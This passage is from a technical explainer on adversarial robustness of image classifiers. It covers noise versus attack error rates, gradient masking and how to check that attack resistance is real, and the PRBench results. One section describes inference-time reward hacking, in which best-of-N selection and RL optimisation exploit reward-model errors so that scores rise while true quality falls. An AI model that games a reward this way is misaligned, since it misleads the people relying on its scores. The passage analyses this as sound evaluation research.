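On ImageNet, where images have about 150,000 values, noise caused errors much less often. ResNet50 classified all 2,000 noisy copies correctly for 97.5% of the images on which the attack had succeeded. Testing with noise alone would have found no errors on these images, although each had a known adversarial example. A run of 2,000 copies without an error gives 95% confidence that the error rate under that noise is below 0.15%, which may be all an assessor needs to know about noise. But it can't rule out a misclassified input close to the image, and Sutton and colleagues conclude that the number of samples needed to find one can grow exponentially with the dimension.

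### No errors in ten million samples

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018; previously titled *Adversarial Spheres*) describes a more extreme case. Each input is a list of 500 numbers that lies on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere it is on. After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere.

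The researchers then attacked the network with up to 1,000 steps of PGD, moving the point back onto the same sphere after every step so that each result was a valid input with a known label. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

If these errors lay beyond a single flat boundary 0.18 away, the network's error rate would be about 3 in 100,000, and it would have misclassified around 300 of the 10 million points from the inner sphere. It misclassified none, so with 95% confidence its true error rate is below 3 in 10 million. The flat-boundary formula therefore overestimates this network's error rate by a factor of at least 100, whereas it underestimated the error rates of the CIFAR-10 networks. A small change in distance is enough to produce a difference this large, since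 a flat boundary with an error rate of 3 in 10 million would be 0.22 away instead of 0.18.

The reason is easier to see in a simpler network whose boundary is an ellipsoid. Its shape depends on 500 numbers, one for each axis, and the network makes no errors if they all lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, at least 325 of the 500 numbers were outside that range, yet the estimated error rate was no higher than one in 100 billion. A random point on a sphere has a small component along every axis, so the network in effect averages the 500 numbers, and their average was well within the range. Only a point that lies mostly along the axes with out-of-range numbers causes an error. Random sampling almost never produces such a point, but an attack can move step by step towards one.

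Gilmer and colleagues also started this network from parameter values that made no errors and continued training it. Training lowered the average loss but made the worst case worse, and after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again. In their experiments with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

Real images do not fill a sphere evenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that they may lie near a much lower-dimensional surface, and considers it unlikely that this geometry alone explains adversarial examples in practice.

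### Adversarial examples as a result of errors in noise

Ford and colleagues regard adversarial examples as the expected result of a model's errors in noise. Training on noise does not remove these errors. One CIFAR-10 network trained on noise with a σ of 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. In two-dimensional slices through image space, errors found by random noise and by the PGD attack belonged to the same connected region, and the attack had found the edge closer to the original image.

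The two accounts share most of their premises. Both use a boundary that is flat near the input, and both rely on the fact that random noise in many dimensions moves the input little in any one direction. In both, an accurate classifier can have errors close to most inputs. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) makes the general argument that in high dimensions even a small error set can be close to most correctly classified points.

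Much of the apparent disagreement comes from how the papers measure noise. Sutton and colleagues set its total length as a multiple of the attack's length, while Ford and colleagues set the standard deviation (σ) on each pixel. The same classifier can look fragile or almost immune, depending on how strong the noise is. In the earlier example of a flat boundary 0.233 from a CIFAR-10 image, noise 24 times as long as the attack causes an error 1% of the time. Noise ten times as long has a σ of 0.042 and causes an error about 1.5 times in 100 million.

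If the noise on each pixel stays the same as images get larger, its total length grows with √n, and the probability of an error need not fall exponentially. Sutton and colleagues warn that their result needs care when the limit applies to each pixel.

Studies disagree about whether training on noise makes a model harder to attack. Ford and colleagues found a moderate improvement, while Sutton and colleagues found little benefit and a substantial loss of accuracy under heavy noise. For birds and cats, training with random changes of up to 0.5 on each pixel value reduced test accuracy from 85.2% to 81.5%, and the share of images on which the attack succeeded rose from 90% to 98%. For aeroplanes and cars, that share fell from 87% to 74%, but accuracy also fell, from 96.5% to 89.5%.

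*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) reports a much larger benefit on an artificial visual task with practically unlimited training data. Restricting the attack to realistic inputs cut adversarial errors by 90%, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. Most of the remaining errors were close to the true boundary between the classes, where people also find examples difficult. The amount of data may explain part of the difference, since each CIFAR-10 pair has only 10,000 training images, but the tasks differ in other ways too.

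Neither account gives a failure rate from the success of an attack alone. The rate also depends on where the model's inputs come from.

### Independent noise

A successful attack is least informative about noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel, because the error rate depends on how strong the noise in use will be, which has no effect on whether the attack succeeds. The formula in the previous section gives a rough estimate of the error rate from the attack distance, but the CIFAR-10 networks and the sphere network show that this estimate can be wrong by orders of magnitude in either direction.

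Measuring the error rate on noisy images is usually easier than inferring it from an attack. Once that rate is known, the attack result adds little unless the acceptable error rate is too low to measure by sampling.

### Noise in a few directions

We can describe many physical disturbances with a few numbers. For a change in lighting, these could be the light's strength and colour. Changing m such numbers moves an image, at least approximately, within an m-dimensional space inside the full n-dimensional one. We can learn more about robustness to this kind of noise from an attack, provided that the attack searches the same m dimensions.

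The bound from Sutton and colleagues then applies with m in place of n. If the noise is confined to 30 dimensions and is ten times as long as the smallest successful attack within them, the bound on the error rate is 43%, and the actual error rate for a flat boundary is about 29%. With the same ratio in all 3,072 dimensions, the error rate was below one in ten million. The rate is higher in 30 dimensions because a much larger part of the noise points towards the boundary.

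A disturbance is more dangerous when it lines up with a direction in which the model is weak, as with the random brightness shift in the previous section. An assessor can check for this by repeating the attack within the disturbance's own dimensions. The distance from an ordinary attack, which can change every pixel freely, is not a substitute. By the subspace result in the previous section, an attack restricted to 30 random directions needs a change about ten times as long. Confining noise of a given total length to random directions does not, on average, push the image any further towards the boundary.

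A fixed disturbance, such as a smudge on a lens, adds roughly the same perturbation to every image. In the two-ball model with n = 3,072, a perturbation that pushes one input past the boundary by at least 0.2 also pushes practically every other input of that class past it. If real networks behave similarly, a smudge in an unlucky place could cause the same mistake repeatedly. But disturbances with only one or two parameters are easy to test thoroughly, because an assessor can step through their whole range instead of sampling it.

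### Selection among many candidates

An attack says most about a model whose output helps to choose among many candidates. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The reward model is a network trained to predict how good an answer is. Suppose that 1.7 answers in a million are bad but receive a higher score than any good answer. The chance that a million independent answers include at least one of these is

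1 − (1 − 0.0000017)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−1.7) ≈ 81.7%

If any of the million candidates contains such an error, the system selects that answer as its output. This raises the failure rate from 1.7 in a million to 81.7%, about 480,000 times as high, without anyone attacking the system. With 10,000 candidates, the rate would be 1.7%. Someone who used all million answers without selection would be just as likely to meet at least one such error, but only one or two of the answers would be bad.

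Only some scoring errors have this effect. The overrated answer has to score higher than all the good ones, and an error that lowers an answer's score makes the system less likely to choose it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a scorer that adds the same constant to every score. Every score is wrong, but the order of the answers does not change, so selecting more aggressively does no harm.

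An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how selecting from more candidates can first raise quality and then lower it. A model produces three answers with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model gives its highest score to the rare, worst answer and its second-highest to the best one. Average quality is 0.74 without selection. Best-of-N sampling, which selects the candidate with the highest reward score, raises it to 0.84 with four candidates because the best answer is usually selected. With 100 candidates, the rare answer appears among them 87% of the time, and average quality falls to 0.47.

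*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this pattern, in which the measured score keeps rising after true quality has started to fall, "inference-time reward hacking." *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds the same pattern in experiments with standard best-of-N sampling. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss the problem because, as *Whether or Where?* (2026) points out, they average over typical answers, while selection concentrates on the few with the highest scores.

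The same thing can happen outside language. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. As the number of candidate actions grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too high. Choosing at random, with better odds for higher-scoring actions, helped only modestly. Favouring high scores too strongly led to the choice of overestimated actions, while favouring them too weakly discarded useful information in the scores.

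The harder a system searches for high-scoring outputs, the more closely its own selection resembles an attack. Best-of-N sampling can return only what the generator produces. If a scoring error affects one in 100 billion of the generator's outputs, it has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing among a million candidates, even if a gradient attack finds it easily. Training a model to maximise the score is a stronger search, because each update can make high-scoring mistakes more common. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, observes that the "adversary" in such a system may simply be the ordinary training algorithm.

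*Reward Under Attack* (2026) used both deliberate attacks and ordinary reinforcement learning to test reward models that score the steps of an argument. The attacks produced high scores for invalid reasoning. Models trained to maximise these scores came to score near-perfectly while their true accuracy stagnated, and part of the increase came from changes in style. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that a function can be right on almost all natural inputs and still be unsafe as the target of an enormous search. When a scorer is used as such a target, an attack that raises the score of a bad output is direct evidence of an error that optimisation may also find.

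## Checking that resistance to an iterative attack is real

An iterative attack can fail because there is no error within the radius, or because the search was too poor to find one. The reported accuracy looks the same in both cases. For example, suppose an ordinary image classifier gives each category a score and picks the highest, and all its scores are multiplied by 1,000. Its answers don't change, so the error set stays the same. But the probabilities it computes from the scores become so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero on most correctly classified images. PGD then has no direction to follow on those images, so the model appears to resist it.

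This is the simplest form of gradient masking. A failed attack matters for assessing robustness to noise mainly because a good search found no errors where the noise might land, and gradient masking keeps the attack from searching well.

### How a search goes wrong

A defence here is any change to a model meant to make attacks fail. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe three ways a defence can spoil the gradient in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

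Some defences include an operation with no useful slope, which produces "shattered" gradients. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of 32 brightness levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. But a change of a few brightness steps can still move many pixels to another level and cause an error. To get round this, the attacker keeps the rounding when computing the network's answer but ignores it when computing the gradient. Each step of the attack is then slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but it still makes progress. Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The original operation has to stay in place when computing the network's answer. Against two of the defences they studied, an attack that replaced the operation in both computations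 was far weaker or failed completely.

Other defences clean up the image by passing it through a network many times, and the attacker has to compute the gradient through every repetition. If each of 150 repetitions halves a gradient that starts at about 1, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the result to zero. In other designs the gradient becomes extremely large instead. The attacker can avoid the problem by searching only among images that the cleaning process leaves unchanged, because the gradient then doesn't need to pass through the repetitions.

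Randomness in a model can also make an iterative attack fail. If the model resizes each image by a random amount or adds noise to its internal values, the gradient is different every time, and a step that works for one random draw may be useless for the next. Expectation over Transformation averages the gradient over many draws to find a direction that works for most of them.

An attack can also fail with an accurate gradient if its loss is unsuitable. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) examines the margin loss, which is the score of the strongest wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The attack succeeds once this difference is positive. It can raise the wrong score or lower the correct one, but these may require opposite changes to the image. In the paper's one-dimensional example, moving right lowers the correct score steeply but also lowers the wrong score.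 An attack that follows the combined gradient moves right until it reaches the edge of the allowed region, where the answer is still correct, even though moving left would have caused an error.

Ma and colleagues trace part of the problem to label smoothing, a common training technique that sets the target probability for the correct class below 100% and spreads the remainder evenly over the other classes. Training an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with label smoothing raised its accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.86%. Its accuracy was still 0% under an attack that works on the two scores separately before combining them.

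This effect accounted for much more of the apparent robustness of some published defences. A model trained with one of them, adversarial interpolation training, had 73.05% accuracy under PGD with 100 steps and five restarts, but only 36.46% under AutoAttack. The accuracy of a network with standard adversarial training fell only from 45.32% to 44.45%. The first model was therefore about 28 points more accurate than the second under PGD, but about eight points less accurate under AutoAttack.

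The attack may also stop too soon. Carlini and colleagues estimate that on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, at an L-infinity radius of 8 brightness steps, gradient attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, though researchers have sometimes needed a million. They see little point in claiming robustness only to short attacks, since few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

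### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, to measure how often published results depended on failures like these. All nine papers argued, but did not prove, that their method could resist an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. The researchers' new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the perturbation limit set in each original paper.

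Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the six defences, and to 5% and 9% for the other two. These figures are for each defence on its own, though some of the papers also proposed combining theirs with adversarial training. The attack that partly succeeded was against an MNIST defence, which kept 55% accuracy. In theory, the principle behind that defence gave no protection, but imperfections in its implementation hindered the attack.

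The two defences without masked gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry's, one of the two, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8 brightness steps. Its original evaluation had included all the checks that Athalye and colleagues later recommended.

These results are old and evaluation has since improved, but gradient masking still occurs. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews more recent cases. TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings. Diffusion purification, which uses an image-generating model to remove perturbations before classification, lost its apparent robustness once researchers correctly computed its gradients and sampled its randomness.

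### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms of masked gradients. An assessor can look for them in the results of standard attacks, without knowing much about the defence.

An iterative attack can make every change that a single-step attack can, and many more, so it should cause at least as many errors. If it causes fewer, it has probably become stuck at a point where no small step raises the loss. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss for a single image after each step. The loss should rise fairly steadily, and if it jumps about, a smaller step size may help.

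If a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, the likely reason is that the model's gradients are misleading and the black-box attack doesn't use them. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs, or build adversarial examples against a similar model and hope they also work on this one. The white-box attacker could do all of that too, so a black-box attack should never have the advantage. Averages can hide such an advantage, so it is better to compare the attacks image by image and look for errors that only the black-box attack found.

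An attack with no limit on the perturbation should reduce any classifier's accuracy to 0%, because it can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. If some accuracy remains, the attack is failing and the result is not evidence of real resistance. For some limited attacks, the highest possible accuracy is also easy to work out in advance. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L-infinity radius of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same plain grey square, so a classifier can only guess the original category. With ten equally common categories, guessing gives 10% accuracy, so a report of 30% at this radius must be wrong.

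Random sampling can find errors that an iterative attack missed. In many dimensions, a random perturbation moves very little towards a boundary, so a gradient attack should easily find any error that random perturbations can reach. Suppose one in 100,000 random perturbations of a fixed L2 length crosses a flat boundary around a CIFAR-10 image. The boundary is then only about 8% of that length away, and a gradient attack that found no error within the full length has missed one close to the image. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a few hundred thousand random samples on each of about a hundred images, starting at a large radius and shrinking it after each error. Finding no errors this way is only weak evidence that the resistance is real, because an attack can succeed where random sampling fails. For the network trained on high-dimensional spheres, an attack found errors where ten million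 random samples found none.

An iterative attack may be failing if a larger perturbation radius does not increase its success. The larger region contains the smaller one, so true worst-case accuracy can never rise with the radius, and it must fall a long way over a wide enough range. If measured accuracy rises, the attack at the larger radius has certainly missed errors that exist. If accuracy levels off well above zero, the attack is probably stuck.

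Any of these signs is a reason to distrust the reported accuracy, but none shows how exaggerated it is. If the attack was badly tuned, fixing it might lower the model's accuracy by two percentage points or all the way to zero. The absence of all five signs is harder to interpret, because Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every kind of masking, and Carlini and colleagues describe their own, longer checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient.

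### A defence that passed every check

Many researchers nevertheless treated the five signs as a complete test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives Parametric Noise Injection as a counterexample. This method adds Gaussian noise to a network's weights or internal values, and training sets the strength of the noise. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

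Popovic and colleagues combined noise injection with adversarial training on 100 ImageNet categories, then attacked the resulting networks with and without averaging the gradient over 25 random draws of the noise. The table shows accuracy under attack for the networks with noise on the weights and one noise strength per layer.

| Radius in brightness steps | Attack | Without noise injection | With it, ordinary gradient | With it, averaged gradient |
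|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Single-step | 72.24% | 77.60% | 71.30% |
| 2 | PGD, 10 steps | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| 4 | Single-step | 61.72% | 71.24% | 60.64% |
| 4 | PGD, 10 steps | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

At a radius of 4, noise injection appears to add almost ten points of accuracy under PGD, but it lowers accuracy by more than six points once the attacker averages the gradient. The same happened with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, although the changes were smaller.

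The table also suggests how the defence could pass a check for the five signs. PGD beats the single-step attack in every column, as it should, because the noise makes the gradient less informative but not useless. The noise still removes a lot of information. At a radius of 4, one step along the averaged gradient was as effective as ten steps along the noisy one. The five signs are good at detecting attacks that fail completely, but they can miss an attack weakened by a poor gradient, because all the comparisons can still come out in the right order.

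Label smoothing can escape notice in a similar way. The ordinary network trained with smoothed labels had 48.09% accuracy under a single-step attack and 10.86% under PGD. Accuracy was lower under PGD, as expected, but the network's true worst-case accuracy was zero.

In Popovic and colleagues' result, most of the model's resistance comes from adversarial training and remains under the better attack. The extra resistance that seemed to come from the noise disappears, which the researchers could see only because they had tested the same network without it. An assessor who receives a report on a model with several protective components should ask for the same comparison.

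### A network that loses accuracy with every extra step

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues contains a more extreme case from 2025. One of their CIFAR-10 networks was trained with a method based on conditional value at risk (CVaR), a finance term for the average loss over the worst share of cases. For each training image, the method draws 20 random perturbations and concentrates on those with the highest loss, without ever running a gradient attack. The table compares this network with an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one of the same design.

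| Training | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini-Wagner, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.01% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 41.79% | 33.45% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 50.86% | 49.46% | 49.18% | 46.34% |

The CVaR network has no worst-case robustness at this radius, but someone who saw only the first two columns of results might well prefer it. In those columns, it is six points more accurate than the adversarially trained network on clean images and nine points less accurate under attack.

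The 20-step result is enough to raise suspicion about the CVaR network's resistance. Doubling the number of steps lowered its accuracy by 8.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the adversarially trained network. An attack that still gains so much from extra steps has not converged, so 33% is no better an estimate of the CVaR network's accuracy under a full-strength attack than 42% was.

Too few steps was probably not the only reason PGD found fewer errors, since the Carlini-Wagner attack also used 20 steps and reduced accuracy to zero. Carlini-Wagner works on the margin between the class scores, whereas PGD normally raises the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability of the correct class. The results suggest that following the cross-entropy gradient was a poor way to find this network's errors. Running PGD for longer might eventually have found the same errors, but changing the loss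 exposed them without extra steps.

This makes a ten-step PGD result on its own very weak evidence. Compared with AutoAttack, it was 4.5 points too high for the adversarially trained network and too high by the full 41.79 points for the CVaR network. The two cases can't be told apart from the ten-step figures alone.

### Accuracy in Gaussian noise as a cross-check

Measuring accuracy in noise requires no gradient, so gradient masking cannot distort it. If a defence has really moved the nearest errors further away, the flat-boundary formula predicts fewer errors in noise too. Suppose a model misclassifies 16% of noisy images at a σ of 0.1, which corresponds to a distance of 0.1 from each image to its nearest error. Its developers add a defence and report an attack distance of 0.5. The error rate in the same noise should fall to about 3 in ten million. If it stays at 16%, either the attack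 has missed much closer errors or the boundary is far from flat.

Ford and colleagues applied this idea to ImageNet defences that other researchers had already defeated, including JPEG compression, reducing the number of brightness levels, random resizing and padding, and several ways of removing noise. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues conclude that a noise test would have exposed the problem at the time, and that people should be very sceptical of a defence that resists small perturbations but shows no gain under any other change to the images.

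The evidence is one-sided because no publicly available ImageNet model at the time had substantial resistance to PGD. The genuine defence used for comparison was Mądry's adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, which did perform better in noise. Most of the failed defences were also of one type, which alters the image before an ordinary network classifies it. Compressing a noisy image, unsurprisingly, leaves it about as hard to classify.

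A model whose resistance is real can still fail the check, as Mądry's MNIST network does. It withstands small L-infinity changes far better than an ordinary network, but in Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.3 its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. In pepper noise, which turns random pixels black, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%.

Ford and colleagues attribute this to thresholding. Nearly all the pixels in an MNIST digit are close to black (0) or white (1). If a network in effect turns values below 0.5 into 0 and values above 0.5 into 1, changing a pure black or white pixel by up to 0.3 has no effect. Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.3 can change a pixel by more than that. It pushes about 5% of the pixels, or 37 of the 784 in an image, across the threshold, and each one then flips completely. Thresholding therefore protects against the small changes allowed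 in the L-infinity test, but not against larger changes to a few pixels. It would not work nearly as well on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, because photographs contain many intermediate values.

The CVaR network's accuracy under noise could easily have misled an assessor in the opposite direction, by seeming to support its 42% accuracy under PGD. When uniform noise changed each pixel by up to 0.12, the network still gave the right answer 68.27% of the time, compared with 47.07% for the ordinary network (counting only images that each network got right without noise). But CVaR training uses uniform noise, so we would expect this improvement whether or not the network can resist an attack. A network trained on uniform noise without the emphasis on the worst draws did slightly better, at 70.48%, and PGD with 20 steps reduced its accuracy to 0.05%.

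Carlini and colleagues advise against training on the same kinds of noise that are later used to test general robustness. Using different kinds of random noise for training and testing only partly solves this, because the benefit of training on one kind carries over to another. The plainly trained network also beat the ordinary one in Gaussian noise at the same setting, by 49.3% to 30.6%.

The noise test is useful for checking an attack mainly when the model does badly. If a model resists PGD but is no better in noise, and it wasn't trained on noise, an assessor has good reason to look for a stronger attack. A good result in noise doesn't show that the attack was strong enough, but it is still valuable to anyone who expects that noise in use, and it stays valid even if the resistance to attack turns out to be false.

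### An order for the tests

It makes sense to start with the tests that need little compute, because if any of them fails, the attack needs to be fixed before running the longer tests.

1. Plot accuracy against the number of steps. Keep doubling the steps until the curve is flat, and use at least ten random starting points. Run the same code on an undefended network, where accuracy should fall to around zero. A flat curve shows that this particular attack, with this particular loss, has done about as much as it can. If the curve is still falling, the last figure on it should not go into a safety argument.

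2. Plot accuracy against the radius, with a single-step attack for comparison, and extend the curve until accuracy reaches zero. This detects an attack that has broken down altogether. Passing leaves room for the kind of partial masking that Popovic and colleagues found.

3. Change the loss and the type of attack. AutoAttack does both, and adversarial examples made against an undefended version of the network are a useful addition. An image should count as correct only if it survives every attack. The result is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy that is fit for comparing models, provided that they all faced the same tests.

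4. If the model has random components, fix the random draw and confirm that the attack then succeeds. If it doesn't, something else is wrong with the attack. Then restore the randomness and average the gradient over many draws. This matters for black-box attacks as well, because randomness often defeats them too. If the model includes rounding or another step without a useful gradient, use a substitute for the gradient of that step. Any robustness that disappears at this stage was a product of the test.

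5. Measure accuracy in Gaussian noise at several strengths and compare it with that of the undefended network. An unexplained lack of improvement justifies more effort on the attack.

These tests don't include the most important one, an adaptive attack. It requires finding out why the standard attacks failed on this model and designing a new attack based on the answer. Carlini and colleagues point out that existing attacks and their default settings have all been tuned on older defences, so even the best available may work badly on a new one.

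An adaptive attack can be faulty, so its designers should first show that it works on a model with known weaknesses. They can also remove the defence's protective parts and attack what remains. If the model still looks robust without them, the attack is faulty. These checks take time and access to the defence. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them, which is a good reason to ask developers to share their code and trained weights.

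If a competent adaptive attack also fails, the assessor can reasonably expect noise inside the radius to cause few mistakes on similar images, though a later attack could still prove this wrong.

Certification removes that uncertainty, but only for the images it covers. A random sample can be used to estimate the proportion of all images from the same source that would have a certificate. If 6,000 out of 10,000 randomly chosen test images have one, that proportion is between about 59% and 61%, with 95% confidence. The estimate may not apply to the images a model receives in use, because they may come from a different source.

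Proofs are often impractical for large networks, and they tend to work best on networks designed to make them easy. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that the best uncertified defences had far higher estimated robustness than anyone could prove, so a low certified figure may reflect the limits of the proof method rather than those of the model. The software that checks the proofs can also be wrong. Talluri cites a test suite that revealed bugs in three established verification programs. Certified images are therefore worth attacking too, because a single misclassification within the certified radius shows that the certificate is false.

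## How well attack resistance predicts accuracy under random noise

An attack result that passes these checks is a fair estimate of a model's worst-case accuracy. Testing whether it also predicts accuracy under random noise requires measuring both on many models. Zhang and colleagues did this for PRBench, the first benchmark devoted to noise accuracy. They trained 229 image classifiers on seven datasets, ranging from MNIST to a 50-category subset of ImageNet, and tested them with four attacks and with random noise. The classifiers use ten network designs, from a four-layer network with 1.1 million parameters to a vision transformer with 307 million.

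### How PRBench trains and tests its models

The 13 training methods include ordinary training, which is the baseline, and training on random noise, which adds a fresh uniform, Gaussian or Laplace perturbation to every image. Laplace noise resembles Gaussian noise but has more extreme values.

Six methods are forms of adversarial training. The plain version trains on adversarial examples made with ten steps of PGD. TRADES, MART, ALP and CLP also penalise the network when the attack changes its output, even if the answer stays correct. KL-PGD uses an attack that changes the network's output probabilities as much as possible, regardless of the correct label. A hybrid method, AT-PR, runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example that lies in the largest region of errors, since random noise is most likely to land there.

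For every dataset except MNIST, the training radius was 8 brightness steps, or 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The noise tests used radii of 0.03, 0.08, 0.1 and 0.12, with 100 random perturbations per image. The main measure is the share of correct answers, averaged over images. A stricter measure is the share of images whose error rate under noise stays within a tolerance, such as 1%.

Both measures leave out images the model gets wrong without noise. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer is not robust in any useful sense.

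The table gives results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under uniform noise. The last four columns show what percentage of its correct answers each network kept.

| Training | Correct without noise | Correct under AutoAttack | Kept at 0.03 | Kept at 0.08 | Kept at 0.1 | Kept at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 76.19% | 61.65% | 47.07% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 90.92% | 82.32% | 70.48% |
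| Gaussian noise | 93.32% | not reported | 99.41% | 96.22% | 92.14% | 85.32% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 97.89% | 96.59% | 94.85% |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 99.55% | 97.74% | 96.33% | 94.55% |
| MART | 82.26% | 46.94% | 99.56% | 97.40% | 95.92% | 93.93% |
| ALP | 73.98% | 48.41% | 99.27% | 96.73% | 95.16% | 93.24% |
| CLP | 81.47% | 49.05% | 99.53% | 97.61% | 96.29% | 94.54% |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 44.77% | 99.63% | 97.86% | 96.54% | 94.72% |
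| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 98.13% | 97.01% | 95.46% |

Every network trained on attacks kept at least 93% of its correct answers at a noise radius of 0.12, about twice as many as the ordinary network. Training on uniform noise also helped under noise, but it left accuracy under AutoAttack at zero, as the CVaR training in the previous section did.

A network can have high average accuracy under noise and still fail often on some images. At a noise radius of 0.03, the ordinary network made at most one error in 100 noisy copies on 89.8% of images. The other 10.2% of images must therefore account for at least 62% of its errors at that radius. The PGD-trained network met the same standard on 98.0% of images.

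### Why the benefit runs mainly one way

Uniform noise with a radius of 0.03 stays inside the region that the attack searched, so it cannot cause an error on an image that has no errors in that region. At most, these are the 46% of images that survived AutoAttack, or 55% of those that the PGD-trained network classifies correctly. But the network kept 99.6% of its correct answers under the noise, so for most of the other correctly classified images, errors exist but fill very little of the region.

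The noise test is much easier to pass than the attack. Uniform noise of this radius has a standard deviation of 0.018 on each value. If the decision boundary is flat, a network fails on 1% of noisy copies when the nearest error is 0.042 away in L2. The attack can move an image up to 1.74, about 41 times as far. A network can therefore be very accurate under noise while the attack can still easily reach its errors. Once the network classifies nearly all noisy copies correctly, training on noise has few mistakes left to fix.

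Adversarial training repeatedly finds remaining errors and pushes the decision boundary away from them, which also makes errors under random noise rarer. This fits the isoperimetric bound, which says that errors can be far from typical noisy images only if they are rare.

### Correcting for clean accuracy

A user needs to know how many of all noisy images the model will get right, including those it would have got wrong anyway. This is

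accuracy in noise = c·p + (1 − c)·q

where c is clean accuracy, p the share of correct answers that survive the noise, and q the share of wrong answers that the noise happens to turn into correct ones. PRBench includes c and p but not q. Since q cannot be negative, the product c·p is a lower bound. The table gives this product for the same CIFAR-10 networks in uniform noise.

| Training | At least, at 0.03 | At 0.08 | At 0.1 | At 0.12 |
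|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.2% | 85.7% | 84.5% | 82.9% |
| AT-PR | 86.1% | 84.7% | 83.8% | 82.4% |

The ordinary network has no resistance to AutoAttack, but in light noise it is nine points more accurate than the PGD-trained network. At a radius of 0.12, it is 35 points less accurate. The Gaussian-trained network is much more accurate than the PGD-trained one at the three smaller radii and matches it at 0.12.

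The missing term, the wrong answers that noise corrects, is unlikely to change the result at 0.03. The PGD-trained network would match the ordinary network's accuracy only if the noise corrected more than half of its wrong answers, and the same noise changes only 0.4% of its correct answers to wrong ones. The near-tie at 0.12 is less certain because the PGD-trained network has more wrong answers for the noise to correct. If noise corrected a tenth of each network's mistakes, the PGD-trained network would be more accurate, at 81.1% compared with 80.3%.

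In stronger noise, the PGD-trained network does better than the Gaussian-trained one. With Gaussian noise at a stated radius of 0.12, their lower bounds are 77% and 66%, respectively. The Gaussian tests are harsher than the uniform tests at the same stated radius, and each network's result in Gaussian noise at 0.08 almost equals its result in uniform noise at 0.1. The ordinary network kept 61.9% of its correct answers in the Gaussian test and 61.7% in the uniform one, while the PGD-trained network kept 96.7% and 96.6%. The strength of the noise therefore seems to matter much more than the shape of its distribution, as one would expect from Han and colleagues' analysis of independent noise.

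Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves noise accuracy "for free", and suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at noise. On these CIFAR-10 networks, however, PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 11 points. It also takes 30 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 3 seconds for training on uniform noise. For light or moderate noise, training on Gaussian noise is the better choice, according to the corrected figures.

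The PGD-trained network's noise accuracy at a radius of 0.03 was also 11.4 points higher on its training images than on test images, compared with a gap of 5.7 points for the Gaussian-trained network. (These accuracies must count all images, including those misclassified without noise, since both networks kept over 99% of their correct answers on the test set.) An assessor should therefore ask which images the developer used to measure noise accuracy.

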